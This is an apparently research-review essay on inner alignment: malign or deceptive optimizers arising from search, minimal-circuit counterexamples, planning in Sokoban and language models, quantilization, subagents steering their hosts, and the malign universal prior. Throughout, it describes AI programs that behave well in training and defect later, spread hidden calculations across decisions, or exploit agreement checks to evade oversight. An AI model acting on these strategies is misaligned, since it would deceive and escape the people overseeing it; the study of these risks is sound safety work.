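The conclusion doesn't specify how likely the search is to return a malign program. Suppose the space holds a trillion programs, one in a million is malign, and the search picks at random from the 1,000 best. The space then contains a million malign programs, but the premises require only that at least one of them be among the 1,000 best. If exactly one is, the chance of returning a malign program is 0.1 percent. If optimizers are unusually good at the task and most optimizers are malign, the chance could be over 90 percent. Knowing the proportion of malign programs in the whole space barely helps to determine which case is real.

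Demski doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks the core of the problem is that nobody has a strong argument that a search will *not* return a malign optimizer. He complains that people rebut illustrations, such as the comparison with evolution, and then conclude that there is no danger. When one person told him that the problem could not arise in a network trained only to predict text, he answered that nobody has the formal tools to say when inner optimizers arise. That is a good reason to look for such tools, but it isn't evidence that a malign optimizer is likely, since people would be just as ignorant if the true chance were one in a billion.

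### Preferring short programs

Machine learning already favours simple models. This would help to exclude malign inner optimizers if they were more complex than benign predictors, but Demski thinks nobody knows how to show that they are. A malign optimizer does seem to need goals, a planning method and enough knowledge of its training to choose when to act on those goals, whereas a benign predictor only has to describe the world. But a good predictor of what people write must describe goals and planning anyway, because people have goals and make plans, and an optimizer could reuse that description with little added length. Inserting a short piece of code may also be enough to make any benign program treacherous.

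If the insertion takes 20 bits, a rule that halves a program's weight for every extra bit will give the treacherous version about a millionth of the original's weight. More training data won't widen the gap, because the two programs make the same predictions until the turn. Some users might accept a one-in-a-million chance, but nobody knows how short the shortest insertion is or how many treacherous versions there are.

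Evan Hubinger goes further in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), arguing that the shortest program that solves a complex enough task may well be an optimizer, because a simple objective and a powerful search procedure take few bits to write down, however much computing they use. Most simple objectives are not what the user wants, and many optimizers with unwanted objectives would gain from passing the test and defecting later. Hubinger notes that this reasoning does not straightforwardly apply to real machine learning, where the training algorithm can't examine all short programs and pick the shortest.

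Short programs are also hard to trust by testing alone. Demski and Garrabrant consider a user who can't understand a program's code and needs it to print only 1s, because a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among programs of length L that eventually print a 0, one takes the longest to do so. To be certain that an arbitrary program of that length is safe, the user would have to watch it for longer than that. This longest wait is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. In the original version, which counts the steps simple machines take before halting, the longest run is 107 steps for machines with four internal states and 47,176,870 for machines with five. Averaging the wait over all programs of length L doesn't help, because there are only exponentially many of them and the longest wait grows faster than any exponential. But a few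 extreme programs dominate that average, so it is a poor guide to a typical program. A user who accepts a small risk may need far fewer observations than one who needs certainty.

### Preferring fast programs

Penalizing running time looks more promising, because a treacherous program has to spend time planning its betrayal and repeatedly checking whether training is over, and an honest one doesn't. In *Open question*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned this idea into a mathematical question about whether a minimal circuit can be a malign optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and a minimal circuit for a problem is one that solves it with the fewest gates. Christiano suspected that a minimal circuit can't be a malign optimizer, because if a circuit works out whether it should predict well, and the answer is always yes, a smaller circuit could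 predict well without that reasoning.

He also explained why this is hard to prove. The natural proof would show how to turn any circuit containing such an optimizer into a smaller one without it. But the optimizer's workings may be so tangled with the useful calculation that no efficient procedure can separate them. A smaller circuit might still exist, so this obstacle rules out that method of proof without refuting the conjecture.

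Hubinger's counterexample starts with a large family of tasks, such as learning from one set of labelled images and then classifying a new image. A circuit that stored the answers to every task would grow with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm can handle all of them with the same gates. With enough tasks, the minimal circuit should therefore contain a learning algorithm, which searches for a good policy and then runs it. Although the circuit is minimal, the policies it finds need not be. If its inner search is biased toward short programs, it may find a deceptive policy on some task. Hubinger then merges the family into a single task that begins with a randomly chosen member of the family. The same circuit is minimal for the merged task, and it will sometimes run the deceptive policy.

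A comment on the post points out that the merging step would work for any property in place of deceptiveness, and never uses the premise that the circuit searches. The case therefore rests on Hubinger's two assumptions, that learning is the most efficient method and that it sometimes finds a deceptive policy. Another commenter disputes the first, arguing that people train image classifiers because they don't know how to write the rules directly, but a minimal circuit could contain the rules and skip the learning. Hubinger replies that he would be surprised if anything beat repeatedly stepping downhill for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter agrees that a plain table of answers would fail there, but still expects good direct rules to beat learning. Hubinger's example suggests that a minimal circuit can contain a search, but that search returns a point on a curve,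 which can't have aims.

In Kosoy's counterexample, the optimizer comes from the data. A user trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent expects this, so during the training games it imitates a different player, chosen so that the best reply to that player's strategy is easy to beat. The minimal circuit that predicts these moves has to reproduce the imitated player. The user wins the training games, then loses the later ones, where conditions have changed. The danger to the user is the same even if, arguably, anyone who asks for a model of an adversary should expect to get one.

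Demski thinks small circuits are likely to contain sophisticated algorithms. A table that covers every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs needs about 10³⁰ entries. If an algorithm can solve the same problem in n³ steps, where n is the number of inputs, it takes a million steps, and a circuit that carries them out is vastly smaller than the table. Much of AI consists of finding such algorithms, so minimizing gates will favour clever methods wherever they exist.

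Another option is to penalize length and running time together. Levin complexity adds a program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time, so doubling the time adds the same penalty as one extra bit. A calculation of about a million steps adds only 20 bits, so calculating an answer is penalized less than storing it whenever storage would take over 20 bits more than the program's own length. A harsher penalty on time would allow less calculation. But a human brain uses roughly the same processing power for each thing it does, so its running time grows only in proportion to its output. Any program's running time must grow at least that fast, so no penalty of this kind can exclude humanlike intelligence without excluding everything else.

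A program could also spread a treacherous calculation over many decisions. Suppose a traffic-control system needs a billion steps to crack a password that would let it act against its operators. If it makes one decision a second and takes 1,000 extra steps with each, it will finish in under 12 days, and no single decision will look slow. Demski and Garrabrant add that a program needs only a little extra code to delay turning against its operators for an enormous time, so limits on computing don't remove the Busy Beaver problem. Some people think that penalties on time make the problem worse, because a program under time pressure benefits from deciding what is worth computing, which requires something like values. Demski thinks there is too little information to judge.

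### Requiring agreement

Another precaution is to train several models and act only when they agree. If at least one is benign and always accurate, the malign ones can block an answer but can't substitute their own. Demski estimates that if 10 percent of training runs yield a safe model, about ten models would give a high chance of including one. With independent runs, ten models give a 65 percent chance, and a 99 percent chance takes 44. Demski doubts that the runs would be independent, since a flaw in the training method would affect all of them. He also doubts that any model would be so accurate that a malign one could never outperform it by luck.

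His most serious objection is that a malign model can control when the system requests human help. The system does this when the models disagree, and a malign model can cause a disagreement at any time. In a self-driving car, it could make the system stop for advice in the middle of an emergency swerve.

### Searching harder

A more powerful search is more likely to run a malign optimizer simply because it runs more candidates. If one candidate in a million is malign and the search draws them independently, it has a 0.1 percent chance of running at least one malign candidate in 1,000 draws and a 63 percent chance in a million draws.

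More search could raise or lower the chance of selecting an optimizer with aims of its own. A weak search on an easy task will usually return a simple rule, because it never reaches anything more elaborate. Demski and Garrabrant worry about searches strong enough to find other strong searches, because the ones they find might recognize that they are in training and behave accordingly. But more search also finds better benign candidates. A reader commenting on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that if the score, the training data and any prior probabilities built into the system together expressed exactly what the user wanted, the best candidate in the whole space would be good by definition. Only an imperfect search could then return a malign one, and searching harder might reduce the danger. Demski isn't persuaded that flaws in the search can be separated so cleanly from flaws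 in the score, data or priors. In practice scores are imperfect too, and a harder search is more likely to find candidates that score highly in ways the user would reject.

Quantilization, a method proposed by Jessica Taylor, limits how strongly a search optimizes for its score. The user starts with a distribution of plans that she trusts, such as those a competent engineer might write. She ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction f, instead of taking the best. Let c be the expected harm from a plan drawn at random from the whole distribution. Restricting the draw to the top fraction f makes each plan there 1/f times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most c/f, even if every harmful plan is in that fraction.

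Suppose that one plan in a million does 1,000 units of harm, so c is 0.001. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve, and that each standard deviation above the average is worth 1 unit to the user.

| Fraction f | Average score of chosen plan | Upper limit on expected harm | Guaranteed expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
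| 0.01% | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

Moving from the top 1 percent to the top 0.01 percent improves the average score by about half, but raises the limit on harm a hundredfold. The last column shows the worst case, and the actual harm may be much smaller. The guarantee is useful only if the user knows that c is small. A small c is plausible for plans like those engineers already write, but not for programs drawn at random, which nobody has reason to trust. The limit covers only the plan she chooses. To pick from the top 0.1 percent, she has to generate and score at least about 1,000 plans, and if scoring a plan means running it, the limit does not cover harm from those runs.

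### Planning inside trained networks

The most thorough studies of inner search concern Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in these studies learned by trial and error, and their designers didn't give them a model of the game or a planning procedure.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether one such network represents its future moves. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict the direction in which the player would later step onto each square or push a box off it. The probes predicted this far better from the network's activity than from the board alone. The plans found by the probes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets,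 and improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps.

Because activity can predict a move without causing it, Bush and colleagues also changed the network's plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take either a short route or a long one, and altered the network's activity to represent the long one. The player took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on which of three layers they altered, compared with 28 to 34 percent for random alterations of similar size. Similar changes to a box's planned route worked in 56 to 81 percent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random ones.

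Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm in a similar network. Of the 96 channels in its memory, 59 hold the plan, and most of these mark the squares from which a box or the player will move in a given direction. When the researchers erased what the plan channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and to 37 plan channels chosen at random, by 41.3 percent. Connections between the channels extend each path a square or so at a time. Negative values at an obstacle spread back along a path and delete it, and where two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In a later talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the same researchers say the network also learned to pace in circles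 before moving a box, which gave it more time to compute.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that inner optimizers exist and that this network is one. Its learned objective also differs from its training reward, though the only harm is some extra steps. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the values in the plan channels don't depend on a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter path anyway, because shorter paths tend to connect a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

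The network may also not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since its preference for short paths comes from the timing of the search and not from an explicit objective. Its memory is laid out as a grid that matches the board, which may make planning unusually easy to learn. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they left open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

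A network can contain a search without always acting on it. Earlier work had found that the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero looks ahead, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors, roughly habits picked up in training, override that look-ahead.

There is evidence that language models plan, but over much shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it represents a future word internally, and that representation both causes the word and shapes the text leading up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Models that plan represent a word such as "accountant" in advance, which causes them to write "an" before it instead of "a". The ability to plan grew with model size. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme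 in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

Models of similar size can differ in this respect. *What's the plan?* (2026) identifies a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". The feature is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where the model could plan the next rhyme, and intervening there can change that rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the line break, and intervening there doesn't change the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about later text that a probe can detect from information that the model uses. All these language models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results may understate how far the largest models plan. But choosing a rhyme early is a way of doing the task well, and none of these experiments found a model planning towards an aim that conflicts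 with its training.

### Powerful optimizers without rivals

A sceptic can reply that heavy optimization often produces no optimizer with rival aims. Evolution and early experience have shaped the human visual system, which is extremely good at turning patterns of light on the retinas into a scene of objects, yet nothing in it seems to work against the rest of the person. If a rich search space and strong selection were enough to produce malign optimizers, one might expect to find them in the visual system.

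The example shows that strong selection for performance isn't enough to produce an optimizer with its own aims. But vision resembles image classification, where Hubinger and colleagues don't generally expect inner search. Seeing well mainly requires fast, accurate interpretation, and touch and movement soon expose mistakes. Tasks that require long plans are different, and the same evolutionary process that produced the eye also produced people who pursue goals other than leaving descendants. The Sokoban network is better evidence for the sceptic, because it plans but shows no sign of working against its training. However, a network that can only move around a small grid has little opportunity to do so.

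## Whether a reasoner can use a subagent's answers without being steered

An agent may be safe even if its search produces a subagent with its own aims. The subagent runs on the agent's hardware, so the agent has carried out every step of the subagent's reasoning. If the agent can learn everything the subagent has worked out, it can make its own decision and ignore the subagent's advice.

In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Taylor describes an agent that asks simulated aliens for a rocket design. The aliens can't observe anything outside the simulation, so everything they know about rockets follows from what the agent already has. Taylor finds this odd, because it is unclear why thinking about how aliens think about rockets should give the agent a better rocket than thinking about rockets directly.

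### The rocket model

Taylor's model has two players, an agent and an adviser that the agent simulates. Each rocket design is a string of bits. One score measures how well the rocket gets to Neptune, and another measures how treacherous it is, meaning how much it serves the adviser's aims at the agent's expense. The agent wants a successful rocket and mildly dislikes treachery, while the adviser wants a rocket that is both successful and treacherous. Suppose success is worth 10 to each of them, and treachery lowers a design's value by 1 for the agent and raises it by 1 for the adviser. The agent then values an honest successful design at 10, a treacherous successful one at 9, and having no rocket at 0.

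The two players also see different strings, each encoding some logical facts, such as the results of long calculations. The adviser reads its string and writes a message. The agent learns the message by running the simulation, then chooses a design.

If the agent can also read the adviser's string, it has all the facts that the adviser used. It can score the designs itself and pick an honest one. It will make the same choice whatever the message is, so the adviser has no way to influence it. By Russell and Wefald's rule, reading the message is then worth nothing, because it can't change the decision. The argument that an ideal agent is always in this position has five steps:

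1. To simulate the adviser, the agent carries out every calculation that the adviser carries out.
2. The agent can learn whatever its own calculations have established.
3. So the agent can know everything that the adviser knows.
4. An agent that knows everything its adviser knows can choose at least as well without the advice.
5. So the adviser can't steer the agent.

### A design that is easy to check but hard to find

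Taylor also describes a case in which the agent can't read the adviser's string. The example uses a hash function, which turns a string of any length into a fixed number of bits that look random. Computing a hash is quick, but the only practical way to find a string whose hash has some unusual feature is to try strings until one works. In Taylor's example, a design succeeds if its hash starts with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if the design itself starts with a 1. An agent searching alone would need about 10³⁰ tries on average, which would take 40 billion years at a trillion tries a second.

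The agent's string contains no information, but the adviser's contains two successful designs, one honest and one sabotaged. The adviser sends the sabotaged one. The agent computes the design's hash, sees the 100 zeros and builds the rocket. It gets 9, although the adviser knew of a design that would have given it 10.

The agent can see that the design starts with a 1, so the adviser hasn't fooled it. It accepts the sabotage because its only alternative is to have no rocket. Running the simulation therefore leaves it better off, though not as well off as an agent that could read the adviser's string. For the simulation to do net harm through the design, the sabotage would have to do more harm than the rocket is worth, and the agent would have to miss it. If undetectable sabotage reduced the payoff by 50, the agent should build the rocket only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is below one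 in five. It can reject the design when the chance is higher, so it loses on average only if it underestimates that chance.

The result also depends on the agents following causal decision theory, as Taylor assumes. Once the sabotaged design has arrived, the agent gains nothing by rejecting it, and the adviser can foresee this. If the agent could commit beforehand to rejecting every design that starts with a 1, and the adviser knew this, the adviser would do best to send the honest design, because it also prefers an honest rocket to no rocket.

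### Extracting what a subagent knows

Taylor's argument depends mostly on its second step. An agent can carry out a calculation without knowing what it has established, just as a clerk can copy out a letter in a language he can't read. In the hash case, a simulated adviser would have the honest design somewhere in the memory that the agent uses to run it, and the agent could test every string it finds there. But if the adviser encrypts its notes with a strong cipher, the agent may have no feasible way to read them.

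The same difficulty arose with minimal circuits. Christiano notes in *Open question* that choosing the smallest circuit amounts to considering every possible way of extracting a malign circuit's useful work, but a real agent has to find one that it has the resources to use. In the rocket example, extraction raises the agent's payoff from 9 to 10. If the resources used for extraction are worth more than 1 to the agent, it does better to accept the sabotaged design.

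The agent can also extract only what the subagent has worked out. If an adviser searched only strings starting with 1, it would have no honest design for the agent to find. An agent that understood the adviser well could redirect the search to strings starting with 0, but only before the search had used up most of its budget.

Taylor suggests that a reasoner might be able to update on every logical fact computed while it runs, so that no subagent ever knows more than the reasoner as a whole. She thinks the main way this could be impossible is if simulating agents with other values were the most efficient way to reason about some facts unrelated to those agents, and nobody could learn from the agents' thoughts directly.

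A commenter on the post imagines a problem that takes about 2ⁿ steps to solve exactly. An algorithm that the agent only partly understands approximates the answer in about n² steps, with a small but unknown bias. For n = 50, that is 2,500 steps instead of about 10¹⁵. The commenter suggests the agent could reasonably treat the algorithm as a presumed enemy that has information the agent lacks. One reply is that the agent must have some reason to believe the algorithm approximates the right answer, and can probably use that reason to learn the same information. That may be so, but learning it might take unreasonably long.

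### Traders that know more than the market

Logical inductors, a theoretical model of reasoning under logical uncertainty, have a version of this problem. The 2016 paper *Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 40 cents means a probability of 0.4. A slow process, such as a theorem prover, adds new facts each day. The traders are efficient programs that buy and sell based on patterns they detect. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that a trader could exploit the market if prices never came to reflect a pattern that an efficient program can identify. A logical inductor must therefore learn the pattern eventually.

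Until it does, some traders know facts that the market price doesn't reflect. Taylor notes that these facts can reach the market only through trades, which are in effect messages from subagents. The earlier bet on a digit of pi shows how a trader might abuse this. A share that pays out if the risky act would succeed costs 40 cents, and the agent will prefer that act to the safe one once the price passes 41.7 cents. Suppose a trader has computed the digit and knows that the risky act would fail, but wants the agent to take it anyway. The trader buys enough shares to push the price to 42 cents, so the agent takes the risky act and gets nothing.

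The trader loses 42 cents on each share it buys at that price, so it can't afford to do this often, and any rival that had also computed the digit would push the price back down. But the trader only needs to move the price briefly, when a decision depends on it, and the guarantee that prices will be right in the long run doesn't protect any particular decision.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Taylor mentions a more extreme case where a trader manipulates the probabilities to bring itself into existence in the real world. This is a thought experiment, since logical induction needs far too much computing power to be practical.

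Another commenter on Taylor's original post guesses that one could pull the traders' knowledge into the market as a whole, but that this would conflict with running the market efficiently. The commenter compares this to the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The hash case has the same form. The comparison makes the conflict plausible, but the commenter gives no proof.

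### How much an overseer would have to understand

Christiano tries to define successful extraction in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He wants an overseer, a system that answers questions, to be better informed than any computation up to a certain complexity. He defines "better informed" by the expectations of an outside judge. If the overseer gives a claim a probability of 70 percent and the computation gives it 20 percent, a judge who knows both figures should also give it 70 percent. The overseer must also be only slightly more powerful than the computation it oversees. Without that limit, the requirement would be easier to meet, because a much more powerful overseer could redo the work by its own methods.

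Suppose a computation produces a design for a computer, with a backdoor that would let an attacker take over. If the backdoor would work, an overseer that meets Christiano's standard will know about it. The computation might still trick the overseer by luck, by relying on an assumption that the overseer thinks is silly but that turns out to be true. A search over many computations might well find a lucky one. Christiano therefore applies the standard to the whole search, including how it selects the winner.

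Some computations are easier to oversee than others. If a program predicts by making deductions from axioms, the overseer can follow the same deductions, see that the axioms fit the data and adopt them. A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder to oversee. If the room contains two people, Alice and Bob, the overseer has to discover how the positions of the atoms relate to facts about Alice and Bob. Christiano hopes this won't be much harder than finding the simulation was.

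Christiano worries most about programs that work but are opaque. The overseer can learn from such a program's record that it predicts well, but may not learn what else the program has worked out. A malign subagent might predict well in order to earn a good record. Christiano is fairly optimistic that a sophisticated enough Bayesian reasoner could recover what an opaque program knows, but he thinks none of the practical methods he lists would meet the standard without further ideas. Taylor's second step is therefore a research goal that a bounded agent can't take for granted.

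### What defence costs

Taylor later concluded that the argument probably works in some cases but not in general. In a follow-up post, she argues that even maximally efficient agents will contain malign subagents and will use part of their resources to defend against them, much as an animal maintains an immune system. She pictures an agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top, subagents with narrower goals below it, and their own subagents below them. At every level, something can corrupt the goal that the level above passes down.

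She argues that at least some defences must be compatible with maximal efficiency. If subagents take over an agent, they will need defences too, or their own subagents will take over from them. Unless this goes on forever, it ends with an agent whose defences work.

Taylor compares the situation to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but it can't then gather food, and it would need defences against further cancers. Any animal able to live as whales do must devote some resources to suppressing cancer, so cancer doesn't put whales at a particular disadvantage against such animals. These defences can evidently work at a large scale. Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* notes that whales and elephants rarely get cancer, even though they have so many cells that could become cancerous.

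A tumour dies with its whale, but a subagent that takes over an AI system might run it competently for other ends. Taylor's argument allows for this, because the new controller would need defences too. The argument implies that some well-defended agent can exist, but that agent may not have the original agent's goal, so the original agent could still lose everything it cared about.

Defence may also take more resources as agents grow. Taylor imagines that the world spends 10 percent more on security against nations, each nation spends 10 percent more on security against its cities, each city does the same against individuals, and so on down to the parts of cells. Total spending on security would then grow by far more than 10 percent. An AI system with many levels of subagents might face the same problem.

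The total work spent on defence depends on whether the overhead adds or compounds across levels. Suppose every subagent directs ten smaller ones, and defence at each level takes an extra 10 percent. The overhead adds if this is 10 percent of the basic work, but compounds if it is 10 percent of everything below, including the defences there.

| Levels | Basic parts | Total cost if defence adds | Total cost if defence compounds |
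|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 2.2 times | 3.1 times |
| 24 | 10²⁴ | 3.4 times | 9.8 times |
| 48 | 10⁴⁸ | 5.8 times | 97 times |

If the overheads at each level add, the total overhead grows with the logarithm of the number of parts, so multiplying the number of parts by ten adds the same amount each time. If they compound, it multiplies the resources needed by the same factor each time. At 10 percent a level, even compounding is bearable for a system with a trillion parts. At 50 percent a level, the same system would need 7 times the resources if the overheads add and about 130 times if they compound. Taylor isn't sure how realistic the picture of nested levels is, and nobody has measured such overheads in an AI system.

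In his reply to the post, Christiano considered an overhead that grows only with the logarithm of the agent's complexity. He thinks the constants are unlikely to be bad enough to make this an unrecoverable problem today. But even a logarithmic overhead would rule out any proof that a defended agent stays within a fixed factor of the best possible efficiency, because the logarithm eventually exceeds any fixed factor.

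### Whether every goal pays the same

A growing overhead would also matter for the orthogonality thesis, which says that arbitrarily intelligent agents could pursue any kind of goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article that Yudkowsky and others edited, distinguishes this from the stronger claim that an agent need be no more complicated or inefficient than its goal requires. If people could work out how to make paperclips for pay, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them. The article concedes that special difficulties in keeping an agent pursuing its goal would contradict the thesis.

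The need to spend resources on defence is a difficulty of this kind. If the burden were the same for every goal, as the whale analogy suggests, agents would be less efficient than the strong thesis implies, but no goal would be at a disadvantage. Christiano describes how the burden could be unequal. An agent whose values are typical of efficient subagents might not defend itself. It would lose something when its subagents took over, but on average it would gain as much when subagents with values like its own took over other agents. An agent with unusual values, perhaps including human ones, would have no such gains to offset its losses, so it would have to spend resources on defence or give up its goal. If the overhead also grew with size, such an agent would fall further and further behind.

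In that case some goals would be harder to pursue than others for reasons unrelated to the goals themselves, and the strong thesis would be false. The weak thesis would still hold, because an agent with any given goal could exist even if some goals were harder to pursue. Christiano thinks this is the most likely way for orthogonality to fail. His argument requires subagents that arise in different agents to have similar values, and there is little evidence about whether they would.

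Taylor goes further in *The Obliqueness Thesis* and rejects the strong orthogonality thesis. She holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, though it doesn't lead all agents to the same ones. One of her arguments is that malign subagents tend to take over simple designs that separate an agent's beliefs from its values, once those designs have enough computing power. She infers that any workable separation will probably look quite different. Her caution is appropriate because her examples are mostly thought experiments about particular designs, and the failure of those designs doesn't show that every alternative would fail.

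## Predictors that simulate adversaries

A predictor that works by comparing programs can also encounter an adversary. The best-known theory of ideal prediction uses every program that reproduces the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Some of those programs may simulate whole worlds, whose inhabitants might be able to influence the predictions. In 2016 Christiano argued that this makes the theory malign.

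### The universal prior

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts with, before seeing any data. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed one that covers every pattern a computer can produce. It gives a string of bits x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum covers the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (The sum leaves out programs that merely add bits to a shorter one already counted.) Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program 10 bits shorter than a rival has 1,024 times as much. A predictor that has seen 0101 compares M(01011) with M(01010) to decide how likely the next bit is to be a 1.

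Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the guarantee that makes this prior attractive. A forecast's loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and one in a thousand gives about 10 bits. The total loss of a predictor that mixes many programs exceeds that of any one of them by at most a fixed amount, which depends on that program's weight. If a 1,000-bit program predicts the data well, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most about 1,000 bits, however much data there is.

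No computer can calculate the universal prior. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by always writing down the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. A computer can generate this sequence, yet the predictor never comes to predict it correctly. People can approximate the universal prior by running programs for a limited time, but Sterkenburg points out that if a computer can follow the rule for when to stop, the result is no longer a universal predictor.

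The prior also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large. The probabilities of a given string under two languages can differ by any ratio.

### How simulated beings could gain influence

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the fullest version of Christiano's argument. It has these steps:

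1. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves.
2. Some of that life cares about other universes, and realizes that its own universe contributes to the universal prior.
3. It can find decisions that people elsewhere will base on the prior, and can control the part of its universe that the program reads as output.
4. It makes this output match the decision-makers' data, so that its program keeps its weight, and then deviates when an important decision depends on the next prediction.
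5. Such programs together have at least as much weight as those that explain the data directly.
6. So these beings control much of what the prior predicts at important decisions.

The first step is the easiest to accept. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, takes very little code and can produce extremely complicated patterns. The universal prior doesn't penalize running time, so a program can run such a world long enough for life to evolve.

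Xu argues that a program that simulates a universe needs no extra bits to predict correctly and then turn malign. The program contains only the laws of the universe and a rule for reading it, and the inhabitants work out the strategy for themselves. In the earlier example of a program that turns treacherous, the betrayal had to be written into the program, which took 20 extra bits.

Xu compares this to a version of Python in which the programmer must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program would be to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and call the command that runs it. If the awkward language had a safety property that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs would lose it. Similarly, the shortest program that makes a prediction might do so by simulating another inhabited universe.

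In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano tells the story from the point of view of a civilization that discovers that a tiny abstract computer could generate its physics, and suspects that it exists only inside someone's universal prior. The civilization devotes a small fraction of its resources to influencing whoever is using that prior. It writes messages in star-sized clumps of matter and in high-energy experiments that might drive the underlying program to produce output, but it never learns whether any of this works.

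### Whose program is shorter

The honest explanation of a sensor's data may also have to simulate a universe, because describing the Earth atom by atom would take an enormous number of bits, while the laws and starting state of the whole universe may be quite simple. The honest program then also needs a pointer that picks out the sensor within that universe, and the pointer could be much longer than the description of the physics.

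Xu estimates how long the simulators' programs would be. People who compete to write short code have fitted the Game of Life into 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads off a cell now and then. The total with the shortest version of the game is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu thinks anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes is reasonable. The estimate for the starting pattern is a guess, since nobody has seen intelligent life evolve in the Game of Life.

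The simulators must also divide their influence among all the strings they might imitate, losing one bit each time their share halves. But they can ignore strings that nobody will use for an important decision. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the simulators' world, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on the important decisions in those universes multiplies the simulators' influence by a billion to a trillion, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits known as the anthropic update.

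Suppose that describing our physics takes 300 bits and pointing to our sensor takes 200, so the honest program is 500 bits long. Describing the simulators' own world takes 128 bits. They attempt the scheme with a probability of only 1 percent, which adds 7 bits, and picking out our universe takes another 300. The result then depends on how many bits they need to find the sensor.

| Assumption | Honest program | Simulators | Which has more weight |
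|---|---|---|---|
| The anthropic update saves the simulators 40 of the 200 bits | 500 bits | 595 bits | Honest, by 95 bits |
| The sensor is one of only 1,000 in our universe worth influencing, so finding it takes 10 bits | 500 bits | 445 bits | Simulators, by 55 bits |
| As in the second row, but the honest program can describe "a sensor worth influencing" in 50 bits | 360 bits | 445 bits | Honest, by 85 bits |

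A 55-bit lead gives the simulators about 36 million billion times as much weight as the honest program. Modest changes in the assumptions reverse even a lead this large, and nobody can estimate the real figures to within 100 bits.

The last row contains the main disagreement. A critic of the argument holds that if predicting some string is unusually useful, there must be a simple reason why, and a program can use that reason to find the string directly, without needing a civilization to look for it. Defenders reply that a robot's camera is no simpler than any other object on Earth, only more important, and that specifying importance directly may take more bits than specifying a universe whose inhabitants will work out what is important. Xu also guesses that the circumstances of an important decision based on the prior contain at least a megabyte of information, far more than it would take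 to specify a 1,000-byte universe. This helps the simulators only if an honest program needs more bits than they do to specify the same information.

In a post listed in LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments*, Charlie Steiner concludes that the universal prior is malign but that this is no big deal. He estimates that the pointer to the observer is by far the largest part of the honest program, perhaps around 100 million bits, because it has to distinguish one observer from similar ones in every branch of a quantum universe. A simulator looking for users of the prior needs very few bits to pick out the only one in a universe. If every similar observer also used the prior, the simulators would have to distinguish among them too and would lose their advantage, so the first person to base a momentous decision on the prior would be the most exposed.

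Different simulators might have opposite aims and cancel each other out. Xu doubts that this would protect the user, because the simplest civilization that cares about a given decision may outweigh all the others. Even 100 equally simple civilizations could each attempt the scheme 1 percent of the time, or strike a bargain. A bargain would take a lot of coordination between civilizations that can't communicate.

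### Aiming at a predictor from inside it

The simulators also need to control the right output. The simplest rules might read a cell from the first moment of the universe, long before any life exists. Xu answers that a program can specify some very large numbers in few bits, so a rule that starts late needn't be much longer. The honest program also faces this problem, because our sensors appear late in our universe too.

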